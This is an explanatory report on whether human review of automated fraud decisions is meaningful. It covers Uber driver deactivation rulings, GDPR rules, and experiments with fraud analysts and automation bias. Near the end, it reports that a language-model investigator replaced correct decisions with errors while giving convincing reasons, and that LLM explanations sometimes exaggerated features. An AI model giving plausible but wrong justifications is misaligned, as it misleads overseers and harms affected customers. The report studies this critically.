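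Four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had sent each of them a message saying it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only the third driver's message described what the driver was supposed to have done.

Uber answered that people had made the decisions. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and sent signals to a specialised risk team. The team's protocols required employees to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court rejected the claim, accepting this process as meaningful human intervention (De Clercq, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making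 Uber*).

The value of a second reviewer depends on the two reviewers judging independently. If each independently confirmed one false accusation in five, both would confirm only one in 25, which helps explain why the procedure impressed the court. But if both employees read the same software report and accept it, the second signature adds nothing to the first.

A month later, the same court ruled the other way in a different case. On 14 April 2021 it held that Uber had dismissed six drivers, five British and one Dutch, by solely automated means and ordered the company to restore their accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But Uber had not taken part, and it called the result a default judgment that was "automatic and not considered", as quoted in IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers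 removed by automated process, court says*. Because the court heard only one side, the ruling is poor evidence of how much review is enough.

The four drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found for three of them on this point. It held that Uber had deactivated their accounts by solely automated means. In the court's words, as quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to after a temporary block, before deciding whether to make it permanent. (WageIndicator gives the judgment's reference as ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796.)

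The two courts had heard much the same description of the procedure but differed over whether a description was enough. BDK Advokati reports that Uber did not explain how human involvement had influenced these particular decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Two employees in Kraków may have reviewed each file carefully, but Uber did not show that they had. The need for such proof is the practical reason for the ICO's advice about keeping a record.

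The third driver lost on this point. Uber said that someone had interviewed the driver before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute this. The court found the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview is good evidence of human involvement because it can produce facts the software didn't have, such as a closed road that explains a detour, and because it is hard to conduct without paying attention to the case. Article 22 doesn't require an interview before every decision, though, and a detailed case note might also have persuaded the court.

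The appeal court also rejected Uber's argument that it could withhold all information about its fraud detection as a trade secret. In October 2023 a court imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber for failing to comply with the ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Access to information is a large part of what people gain when a court classes a decision as automated, because a driver who knows only that "fraud" ended the account has nothing specific to rebut. In a related case in March 2021, the district court had ordered Ola, an Uber rival, to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out.

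### Suspended first, reviewed later

The court cases concerned permanent deactivation. Uber's software also suspended drivers temporarily, and those suspensions led to a much larger penalty. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch AP took over the case because of where Uber has its headquarters. In a decision dated 17 August 2026, it fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022.

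According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch regulator AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud and when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings. The suspected fraud included taking needless detours to inflate a fare and accepting trips with no intention of completing them, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

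Uber replied that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never made one permanent without human review. It denied ever automating permanent deactivations, which contradicts the AP's finding about low ratings. It also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated for low ratings in 2021. Uber has said it ended the practices years ago, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026).

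The 126 figure covers one year and excludes fraud suspensions. The AP has not published its own count of affected drivers, so nobody outside the case can tell how many people lost income because of a fraud signal. Even if Uber always kept its promise of human review before permanent deactivation, that review applies to a later decision than the one the AP objected to.

Suppose software suspends a delivery courier at six on Friday evening. At ten on Monday morning, a reviewer opens the file, sees from the photographs that the parcels arrived, and restores the account. The reviewer decided, correctly, not to deactivate the courier permanently, but the software alone had made the separate decision to suspend, which kept the courier out of work for 64 hours. Because the reviewer could end the suspension but had no influence over whether it happened, the involvement would have come too late under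 the ICO's draft. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, made the same point about Uber's drivers, as quoted by PPC Land: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

Uber's argument about short suspensions is probably its strongest legally. Article 22 covers only decisions with a serious effect, and guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018 list a prolonged or permanent impact as one sign of such an effect. A ten-minute block on a quiet afternoon would matter far less than the loss of a weekend's work. But duration is only one sign, and no legal text sets a minimum number of hours. A driver who depends on the app earns nothing from it during a suspension, and can't know at the start that it will be brief.

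Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* on 8 October 2026. The amount may well change. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled or were still considering challenges to close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines. The Dutch regulator (AP) set Uber's fine at about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover, a little under half the legal maximum. Its summary doesn't divide the fine between the automated decisions and the lack of information.

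### Scores from another company

In Uber's case, the company that ran the software also deactivated the drivers. But often one company calculates a score and another acts on it, and each can then say the other made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in Case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a woman who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

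The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low enough score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The court reasoned that counting only the lender's final step would leave a gap in protection, because the agency that understood the score would have no duty to explain it and the lender usually couldn't explain it.

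Fraud detection has many similar arrangements, and the ruling probably reaches some of them. A bank might buy an identity-fraud score and close nearly every account that exceeds a certain value. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, the vendor could be the one taking the automated decision, even if a bank employee clicks the button. The effect on the customer still has to be serious, so a score that costs someone a pair of headphones would rarely qualify. The court also left "strongly" undefined, so it is unclear how the ruling applies when an employee investigates each case and nearly always agrees with the score. (The ruling does not bind UK courts, since it came after the UK left the EU.)

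### Rules for banks, high-risk AI and California

Article 76 of the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows banks and other covered firms to use automated processes, including AI, to reach decisions about customers. But it requires meaningful human intervention in any decision to accept or refuse a customer, end the relationship, carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or change how closely the firm checks someone. The intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, so accuracy is part of the rule itself, unlike in the ICO's draft. The customer can also obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity to the authorities.

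Money laundering is a different offence from payment fraud, but stolen money usually passes through somebody's account, and the bank may close that account under these rules. The list includes ending a customer relationship but not temporarily freezing a payment within one, so the bank still has to check the freeze against Article 22 of the GDPR.

The EU's AI Act sets strict duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including designing them for human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, but the Act exempts those used to detect financial fraud. These duties therefore mostly don't apply to a bank's fraud model, and they have yet to take effect. The exemption doesn't extend to the Act's other high-risk categories. An EU benefit agency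 that uses AI to decide whether to reduce or reclaim a benefit, or a platform that uses it to end a worker's contract, may have a high-risk system even if its purpose is to find fraud.

California has the clearest short definition of human involvement. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as lending, housing and work. Human involvement takes a decision outside these rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. The requirement to consider other information improves on the ICO's draft, since a Californian reviewer could not ignore the courier's photographs just because the software had never used them.

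### When there is no time for a person

These requirements seem impossible for a bank to meet when it blocks payments. A card payment takes a moment to authorise, and an instant transfer in the euro area has to arrive within ten seconds, which is too little time for an analyst to read a case. If a person had to approve every block in advance, the bank would have to let frauds through or delay everybody's payments. Once a stolen transfer has moved through a few more accounts, the victim may never recover the money.

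Most blocks of this kind fall outside the rules because refusing a single payment seldom has a serious effect. The customer can try another card or phone the bank. But some refusals do have a serious effect, such as when someone loses a flat because their deposit was refused. The ICO advises organisations that can't identify such cases in advance to give everyone the safeguards.

Under the ICO's draft, software that only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as a list of the payment cards a business accepts, is not making a decision of its own. A shop that refuses all prepaid cards might therefore fall outside the test, while a shop whose model weighs forty signals and refuses far fewer honest customers would fall within it, at least if the refusals were serious enough. It is unclear how far this exception extends, and a company could try to describe something like Bank of America's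 three-indicator filter as a simple rule. Uber's software also ran on rules, dozens of them, but the Amsterdam appeal court still found that Uber had used it to profile drivers.

Even when the effect is serious, UK law clearly allows a bank's software to freeze an account within a second, without any human involvement, if the bank meets the two restrictions and provides the four safeguards. Review after the freeze is part of what makes the automated decision lawful, but it doesn't turn the freeze into a human decision, and the bank shouldn't describe it as one.

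When the police and other public authorities process data for law enforcement, the Act lets them skip the four safeguards if, for example, warning a suspect would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Banks and delivery platforms can't use this exemption, although acting first and promptly reconsidering would suit many of them.

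In the EU the bank needs one of the three exceptions. The GDPR's preamble offers some support for fraud prevention, since it lists monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as something that EU or national law may authorise. The contract exception is less certain, because a customer could argue that automation isn't necessary if a person could have made the same decision more slowly.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to settle that argument by rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the new text, an organisation would not be barred from leaving a decision to software just because a person could take it. PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under this text. That may be true, but Uber would still have had to show that suspending drivers was necessary for its contracts with them, and the proposal would not have excused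 its failure to inform them.

The argument from speed is also much stronger for some frauds than for others. A bank has seconds to stop a transfer to a thief. A platform that suspects a driver of padding last week's fares has more time, because the trips are over and it could withhold the disputed fares while someone checks the routes. Even at the bank, the urgency justifies only the first block. By the next morning the money is safe, and a person has had time to decide whether to keep the rest of the customer's account frozen.

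Where software does act first, the person affected generally has to ask for a human to intervene, and many don't know they can. PPC Land reports that in a survey the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention in automated decisions about them.

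## What experiments with professional fraud analysts found

Very few experiments have tested whether professional fraud analysts are right more often than the software. Two of them involved the same three analysts at the online merchant mentioned earlier, which reviews orders that score between 500 and 617. The orders are old, dating from autumn 2019, but no later experiment has measured fraud analysts' performance as directly.

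### Two experiments with opposite results

In both experiments, the analysts first judged orders from the order details alone. They then judged a fresh set with the model's fraud score also on the screen. In the last stage, they saw the score with an explanation of it.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) simplified the task by picking orders so that half were fraudulent and by letting the analysts only approve or refuse them. The first two stages had 200 orders each. A year later, Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 orders in each condition, the review band's real fraud rate of 15%, and the option to escalate an order.

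| | 2021, details only | 2021, with score | 2022, details only | 2022, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.0% | 51.0% | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Share of fraud caught | 35.9% | 25.0% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Share of good orders refused | 15.7% | 19.6% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Seconds per order | 59.5 | 44.6 | 79.2 | 51.3 |

Seeing the score made the analysts faster in both experiments. In the 2021 experiment, it also made them less accurate, leaving them about as accurate as a coin toss. In the 2022 experiment, it made them more accurate, but entirely because they refused fewer legitimate customers, and they still missed about half the fraud.

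The artificial half-and-half sample explains the analysts' low accuracy in 2021, but not why the score made them less accurate. If they had kept their 2021 error rates on a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% from the details alone, almost exactly what the second experiment found. With the score, it would still have dropped to about 72%.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic mix also misled the analysts because it didn't match what they expected. Analysts used to finding fraud in one order out of seven will approve most orders, and in the 2021 sample that meant approving many frauds. This is plausible, but the analysts presumably had the same expectations in both stages, so it is unclear why seeing the score would have made their decisions worse.

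Chance may better explain the fall in accuracy, which had a p-value of 0.08 and counted as significant only because Jesus and colleagues had set their limit at 0.10. They also reported that agreement between the analysts fell from 76.67% of paired judgements to 63.33% once the score appeared. Those percentages match 23 and 19 agreeing pairs out of 30, and 30 is the number of pairs that three people judging ten shared orders would produce. Jesus and colleagues thought the shared set might be too small.

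The 2022 experiment was larger and closer to the analysts' real work, so it deserves more weight. The 2021 result is still a reason for a firm to test how a score affects its own reviewers before adding one to their screens.

### Accuracy and money

As in the earlier example of a million payments, accuracy is a poor measure of performance. About 85% of the orders in the 2022 experiment were legitimate, so someone who approved every order would have been more accurate than the analysts were, with or without the score.

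Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore judged the analysts mainly by a measure they call percent dollar regret. It is the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{\sum_{\text{good orders refused}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i\;+\;\sum_{\text{frauds approved}}\alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{all good orders}}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

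Here v is the value of an order. The merchant's customers came back 2.3 times a year on average, and from this the researchers estimated that a good customer's future purchases are worth three times the current order (λ = 3). A refused customer gives up on the purchase with probability β = 0.5 (the others pay with a different card) and never returns with probability δ = 0.1. A missed fraud costs three times the value of the order (α = 3), partly because it may attract more fraud.

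For a 100-dollar order, a good sale is worth 400 dollars, a wrongful refusal costs 50 + 30 = 80 dollars, and a missed fraud costs 300 dollars. The earlier routing example used the same proportions, and its reviewer's error rates also came from this experiment.

Now take 1,000 orders of 100 dollars each, of which 150 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would bring in 340,000 dollars.

| | Frauds approved | Good orders refused | Accuracy | Loss |
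|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 150 | 0 | 85% | 13.2% |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 850 | 15% | 20.0% |
| Analysts, details only | 77 | 159 | 76% | 10.5% |
| Analysts, with score | 76 | 102 | 82% | 9.1% |

Approving everything gives the highest accuracy but clearly costs more than the decisions of either group of analysts. The score prevented 57 good customers from being refused, which improved accuracy by almost six points but was worth only 80 dollars a customer.

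The published losses are 9.5% without the score and 8.9% with it. They differ from those in the table because real orders vary in value, and the analysts' mistakes probably fell on somewhat cheaper orders than average. The improvement of 0.6 percentage points was not statistically significant, but the 90% confidence interval for the analysts with the score runs from about 7% to 11%, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain that would matter to the merchant.

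The analysts' advantage over approving everything depends heavily on α, the cost of a missed fraud as a multiple of the order's value. At α = 1, approving everything would lose 4.4% and the analysts with the score would lose 4.6%, before counting their wages. The analysts match approving everything when α is about 1.1 with the score, or about 1.7 without it. The true α is very likely above 1, because the merchant also pays a surcharge on a disputed payment. But the α of 3 came from asking the analysts, so the case for their usefulness rests partly on a number they supplied.

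Amarasinghe and colleagues varied all these costs, with α running from 1 to 6, and never found a significant difference in loss between any two conditions, so their conclusion about the score and the explanations is fairly robust. The results don't show whether the review was worth doing, because approving everything was not one of the conditions.

### Explanations made analysts slower and surer

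Each explanation in these experiments listed the six features, out of about 112, that most influenced the score. Features pointing towards fraud appeared in red and those pointing away from it in green. Three standard methods produced the lists: LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter.

| 2022 condition | Loss | Fraud caught | Seconds per order | Sure of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 8.9% | 49.3% | 51.3 | 24% |
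| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 67.3 | 27% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 65.6 | 33% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 57.7 | 36% |

None of the explanations measurably improved the analysts' decisions, and two of them slowed the analysts significantly. The analysts still felt more confident with explanations. Their confidence was highest with LIME, which also had the largest loss, although the differences in loss could be due to chance.

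Amarasinghe and colleagues added two placebo explanations, one listing features picked at random and the other listing irrelevant facts, such as whether the amount contained a 4 or what the last two digits of the card number were. The analysts rated both as poor information, but their losses with them (9.0% and 9.7%) were about the same as with the real explanations. This suggests that the content of the real explanations probably did little to improve the analysts' decisions.

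The explanations may have been too unreliable to use. In the 2021 experiment, LIME and TreeInterpreter had only 23.5% of their listed features in common when explaining the same scores. One feature appeared in almost 90% of LIME's explanations, so an analyst would learn little from seeing it on another order.

In interviews, one analyst described giving up on explanations that made no sense and working faster as a result, while another carefully double-checked them. The analysts wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been in the past, which the screen did not show. They also said that they get regular feedback on their mistakes in their normal work. The experiment gave them none, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation deserved attention.

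Explanations can help more in other settings, such as lending. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment that varied whether loan evaluators could see the main signals behind an algorithm's output. Evaluators and the algorithm together outperformed either alone when the evaluators overrode it mainly where it seemed self-contradictory. Overriding it too often made decisions worse. This result may not apply to fraud queues, because loan evaluators have far more time than a fraud analyst with a minute per order.

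### Three analysts, one order of stages

The three analysts were the merchant's entire internal fraud team. This makes the experiment realistic for that merchant, but a sample of three can't show how fraud analysts behave in general. Each condition in 2022 also contained only about 75 frauds, so luck alone could move the share caught by roughly eleven points in either direction.

The stages always ran in the same order, so the analysts had judged 500 orders from the details alone before they saw the score. Some of the improvement may be due to practice. The analysts may also have become more lenient over time. They approved 72% of orders in the first stage, 81% in the second and about 86% in the placebo conditions, which came last. The share of fraud they caught also fell, to 30% in the condition with irrelevant facts. Growing leniency would lead them to refuse fewer good customers, whatever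 information they were shown.

No senior analyst examined the escalated orders. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that one would have reached the right answer every time, and added ten minutes to the decision time for each. Some of the fraud counted as caught was therefore only assumed to have been caught.

Counting escalated orders as correct does not seem to have created the gain in accuracy. The analysts escalated 5.9% of orders when they had only the details and 2.2% when they had the score, so the assumption raised measured accuracy more without the score than with it. Excluding escalated orders, the analysts were right about 75% of the time without the score and 82% with it.

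The assumed ten minutes per escalation matters much more for the time saved. The score cut the average review time per order from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds, or by about 28 seconds. Roughly 22 of those seconds come from fewer escalations, and only about 6 from a quicker first look. At a merchant whose senior analysts need half an hour per case, the same drop in escalations would save over a minute per order.

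### The model on its own

Neither paper compares the analysts with the model deciding alone in the review band. Merchants most need this comparison, because the realistic alternative to a reviewer is a single cutoff inside the band. As in the routing example, the best cutoff is a 21% chance of fraud. The analysts did better than a policy of approving everything, but that policy is much easier to beat than a cutoff, and part of their success may have come from the score they were reading.

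Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) supply some of the missing numbers in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, although they were studying whether a small model could stand in for analysts when researchers want to test explanations cheaply. They trained such a model on 1,000 orders from the review band, giving it the order details, the original fraud score and, where there was one, the explanation. They reported the loss for this model, the merchant's own model and the analysts.

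| What the analysts saw | Merchant's model alone | Retrained model alone | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |

In the first three rows, the models and the analysts judged the same orders. In the last row, the two sets of orders may not fully match. The confidence intervals within every row overlap, so no row shows a clear winner.

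The analysts did slightly better than the merchant's model in each row. But that comparison depends on the cutoff score at which the model would refuse an order, which Martin and colleagues do not report. The model's average loss was 12.7%, close to the loss from approving every order in the worked example, so it may have refused very few of these orders. A better cutoff might have eliminated the difference without extra labour.

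The retrained model did better than the analysts in three of the four rows. Martin and colleagues also counted how often the model and the analysts agreed, and how many of the orders in each group were fraudulent. The figures below combine the three sets with explanations and leave out the 43 escalated orders.

| | Analyst approved | Analyst refused |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model would approve | 1,103 orders, 7.5% fraudulent | 119 orders, 11% fraudulent |
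| Retrained model would refuse | 145 orders, 37% fraudulent | 88 orders, 66% fraudulent |

The analysts clearly had some ability to spot fraud, since among the orders that the model would refuse, fraud was much more common when the analyst refused too. But the merchant should refuse an order only when the chance of fraud is above 21%. Whatever the analyst decided, the fraud rate was below 21% for orders the model would approve (top row) and above 21% for orders it would refuse (bottom row). Whenever the two disagreed, the merchant would therefore have done better on average to follow the model, assuming that orders in each group had similar values.

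With different costs the analysts become useful again. If refusing a good customer did as much harm as missing a fraud, as it might when rent money is at stake, the cutoff would be 50%. The 145 orders that the analysts approved against the model's advice would then be worth approving, because 63% of them were legitimate, while the 88 that both refused would still be worth refusing. (A model with a higher cutoff might find many of those 145 orders by itself.)

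There are good reasons not to conclude that the model outperformed the analysts. Martin and colleagues chose its settings from twelve combinations using the same orders on which they then tested it, which inflates its measured performance. They also trained and tested it on orders from the same few weeks, whereas a model in use has to detect fraud in later orders. The table of disagreements covers only the conditions with explanations, in which the analysts caught about 39% of the fraud. With the score alone, they caught 49%, and their loss was slightly lower than the retrained model's.

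Still, the merchant's experiments don't show that its analysts improve on a well-tuned model, and the best available comparison slightly favors the model. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts and the model pick up the same signals, which would explain why the score did so little to reduce the analysts' losses. If so, an analyst who only rereads the data the model has already used will seldom add much, while a senior analyst who phones the customer learns something the model didn't have. That call may be the most valuable part of the merchant's review process, but the experiment assumed its result rather than measuring it.

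### Newer tests with language models

Language models can now write the explanation in plain sentences, and some can investigate a case themselves, but there is little evidence about how they affect reviewers. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation and counted three with evidence from humans or users. Even this count is generous, because one of the three is the *FAA Framework*, whose developers had no fraud expert available and used another language model to grade the evidence in its reports. A second source tested how 750 participants responded to phishing warnings, which is a different task from reviewing a queue.

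The most relevant new evidence comes from OCBC, a bank in Singapore where three full-time analysts look for money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which the bank replaced its old rules with a new model, and a language model turned the main reasons for each alert into a short list of red flags. The analysts confirmed about 270 of 302 alerts as mules (89%), compared with about 130 of 211 a month (61%) under the old rules. They said the written reasons took less effort to use than the charts in an earlier version.

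The bank changed the model and the explanations together, so the figures can't show what the explanations contributed. The new model may well have found better alerts. The analysts' own verdicts also determined which alerts counted as correct. Reading a list of red flags may make an analyst more likely to confirm an alert, and every unwarranted confirmation would have raised the success rate.

Zhang and colleagues had evaluators check the written reasons, and the language model the bank chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The models they tested sometimes exaggerated the importance of a feature, occasionally by a factor of ten. All 20 alerts in this check involved confirmed mules, so it doesn't show how convincing the red flags would look for an innocent customer. The reduced effort does not necessarily mean better decisions, since the merchant's analysts also liked explanations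 that did not measurably improve their decisions.

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, used a language model as the investigator instead of human reviewers. It received the uncertain cases from a synthetic set of mobile payments and could look up the transaction, the fraud model's score and reasons, the connected accounts and similar past cases. It was right 65.0% of the time, while applying a cutoff to the fraud model's score was right 71.7% of the time. When the investigator disagreed with the fraud model, it usually replaced a correct decision with an error. It gave a coherent reason each time, so a human supervisor who read only those reasons would have had little reason to object.

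Sharma tested the second opinion against the model alone, a comparison that the merchant's experiments left out. Gabani proposes a controlled study of whether case summaries written by a language model make human reviewers more accurate, faster or too trusting. The study would need a condition in which the fraud model decides without reviewers. Otherwise, even a clear improvement in the reviewers' work would not show that the firm needs them for those cases.

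## Why reviewers miss or catch a model's errors

The merchant's analysts missed about half the fraud whether or not they could see the model's score, so deferring to the score can't be the main reason they missed it. Reviewers can also make mistakes because fraud is rare in their queue, because a long run of false alarms has made them less attentive, or because they are reading the same misleading data the model used. These causes look alike from outside because the software's mistake stands in each case. But warning reviewers not to trust software too much won't help those who never had the evidence to contradict it.

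### Accepting the software's answer

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong output, such as a false alert (a commission error), or to fail to act because the software raised no alert (an omission error). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act mentions, although researchers had documented it in aviation long before. They add that it is hard to prove in a particular case because someone has to know what the right decision would have been.

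An experiment can solve that problem by planting the errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI but actually chosen by the researchers, and participants had to decide whether it was right. The researchers made the first three figures either all right or all wrong to test whether first impressions of the AI mattered. The results covered only the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

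Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions printed on the screen. In another table, the AI's figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. This suggests that many participants lacked the knowledge to check the harder figures, and that over-trusting the AI was only part of the problem.

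Overall accuracy was 66% to 68%, while someone who rejected all seven figures would have scored 57%. No group worked without the AI's suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

Neither first impressions nor a bonus for the most accurate participants made a measurable difference. Participants rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the right value after each rejection. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy did not suffer. Requiring a written justification for every override might similarly lead fraud reviewers to make fewer overrides, both correct and mistaken.

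Some participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The more sceptical ones missed fewer errors and were more accurate, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have been better at checking for some other reason.

### Experts working on real cases

Fraud analysts differ from crowd workers paid a couple of pounds for an unfamiliar task. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared studies that had reached different conclusions about automation bias. All four studies that found little or no bias had tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three other studies that tested experts on realistic tasks did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker than that from studies of crowd workers.

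One explanation is that people check more carefully when the result matters to them. However, the comparison includes only seven studies of experts, and the studies it compares differed in many ways. Experiments with experts are scarce in general. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used lay people or crowd workers.

The best evidence from real work comes from a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a model gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also labelled some high-scoring cases "mandatory", so staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The county later discovered that some of the model's inputs had been wrong, often because a database query had returned zero. In *A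 Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They overrode the label in the other 43%, although doing so took extra effort. Investigating a mislabelled case isn't necessarily an error, because a family can need help even if its correct score falls below the cutoff.

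Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes supported these choices, since more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

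De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline staff clearly corrected scores that were too high only at the top of the scale. That is less encouraging for fraud review, where the job is mostly to clear innocent people whose scores are too high. The hotline staff may have been deliberately cautious, since overlooking an abused child is worse than visiting a safe family.

It probably helped that these reviewers had heard the call, had learned the job before the model existed, and could open the original records, which still held the correct information. A new fraud analyst who has always worked with a score on the screen may have none of these advantages.

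### When there is little to find

People looking for something rare tend to miss more of it, even if each instance is no harder to recognise. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. The students knew what share of each batch was cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As the share rose, they missed fewer but wrongly flagged more healthy cells.

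Training may not remove the effect. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites a 2013 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets.

Some of this caution makes sense. If nine in ten cells are healthy and an image is unclear, "healthy" is the better guess, provided that both possible mistakes are equally bad. In fraud review, they seldom are. Under the costs assumed for the merchant, an analyst should refuse an order once the chance of fraud passes 21%, well below the 50% at which fraud becomes the more likely explanation.

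Adding reviewers did not solve the problem. Epping and colleagues took a majority vote among one, three, five or seven students, and in the 10% batches larger groups missed more. If each person independently misses an item with probability m, a majority of three misses it with probability

$$m^3+3m^2(1-m)$$

This is lower than m only when m is below one half, because a majority vote strengthens whatever most people already tend to do. When m is 51.1%, a majority vote of three people would miss about 51.7%.

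The effect also works in reverse. When 90% of the cells were cancerous, students wrongly flagged more than half of the healthy ones. OCBC's analysts confirmed a similar share of their alerts, 89%, as money mules. They investigate accounts rather than glance at pictures, so the student figure probably doesn't apply directly to them. But innocent customers are rare among their alerts, so the analysts may expect the next account to be a mule too.

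People's expectations seem to depend heavily on the feedback they get. In a field experiment, 290 people on a medical labelling app sorted cells of which 20% were cancerous. They got immediate feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. When 20% of these feedback images were cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. When half were cancerous, they missed fewer and wrongly flagged more, although the other images had not changed.

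The merchant's analysts got no feedback during the 2021 experiment, which may be why they kept expecting an ordinary queue even though half the orders were fraudulent.

Epping and colleagues also asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no. The groups' average probabilities were consistently too low for cancerous cells, so software could correct them using the images with known answers. After correction, groups of nine missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the healthy ones. Groups of nine that voted yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells.

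### Too many alerts

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them false. Unlike the prevalence effect, it should grow with the number of alerts even if the share of real fraud stays the same. It is a plausible cause of careless review, but none of these experiments isolates it. Beck's participants judged only ten tables, which the researchers warn may have been too few for fatigue to appear. Participants sped up from 71 seconds per table on the first three to 48 seconds on the rest, but practice would explain that equally well. The merchant's analysts grew more lenient in their second experiment, but this is no clearer evidence of fatigue because the information on their screens changed between stages.

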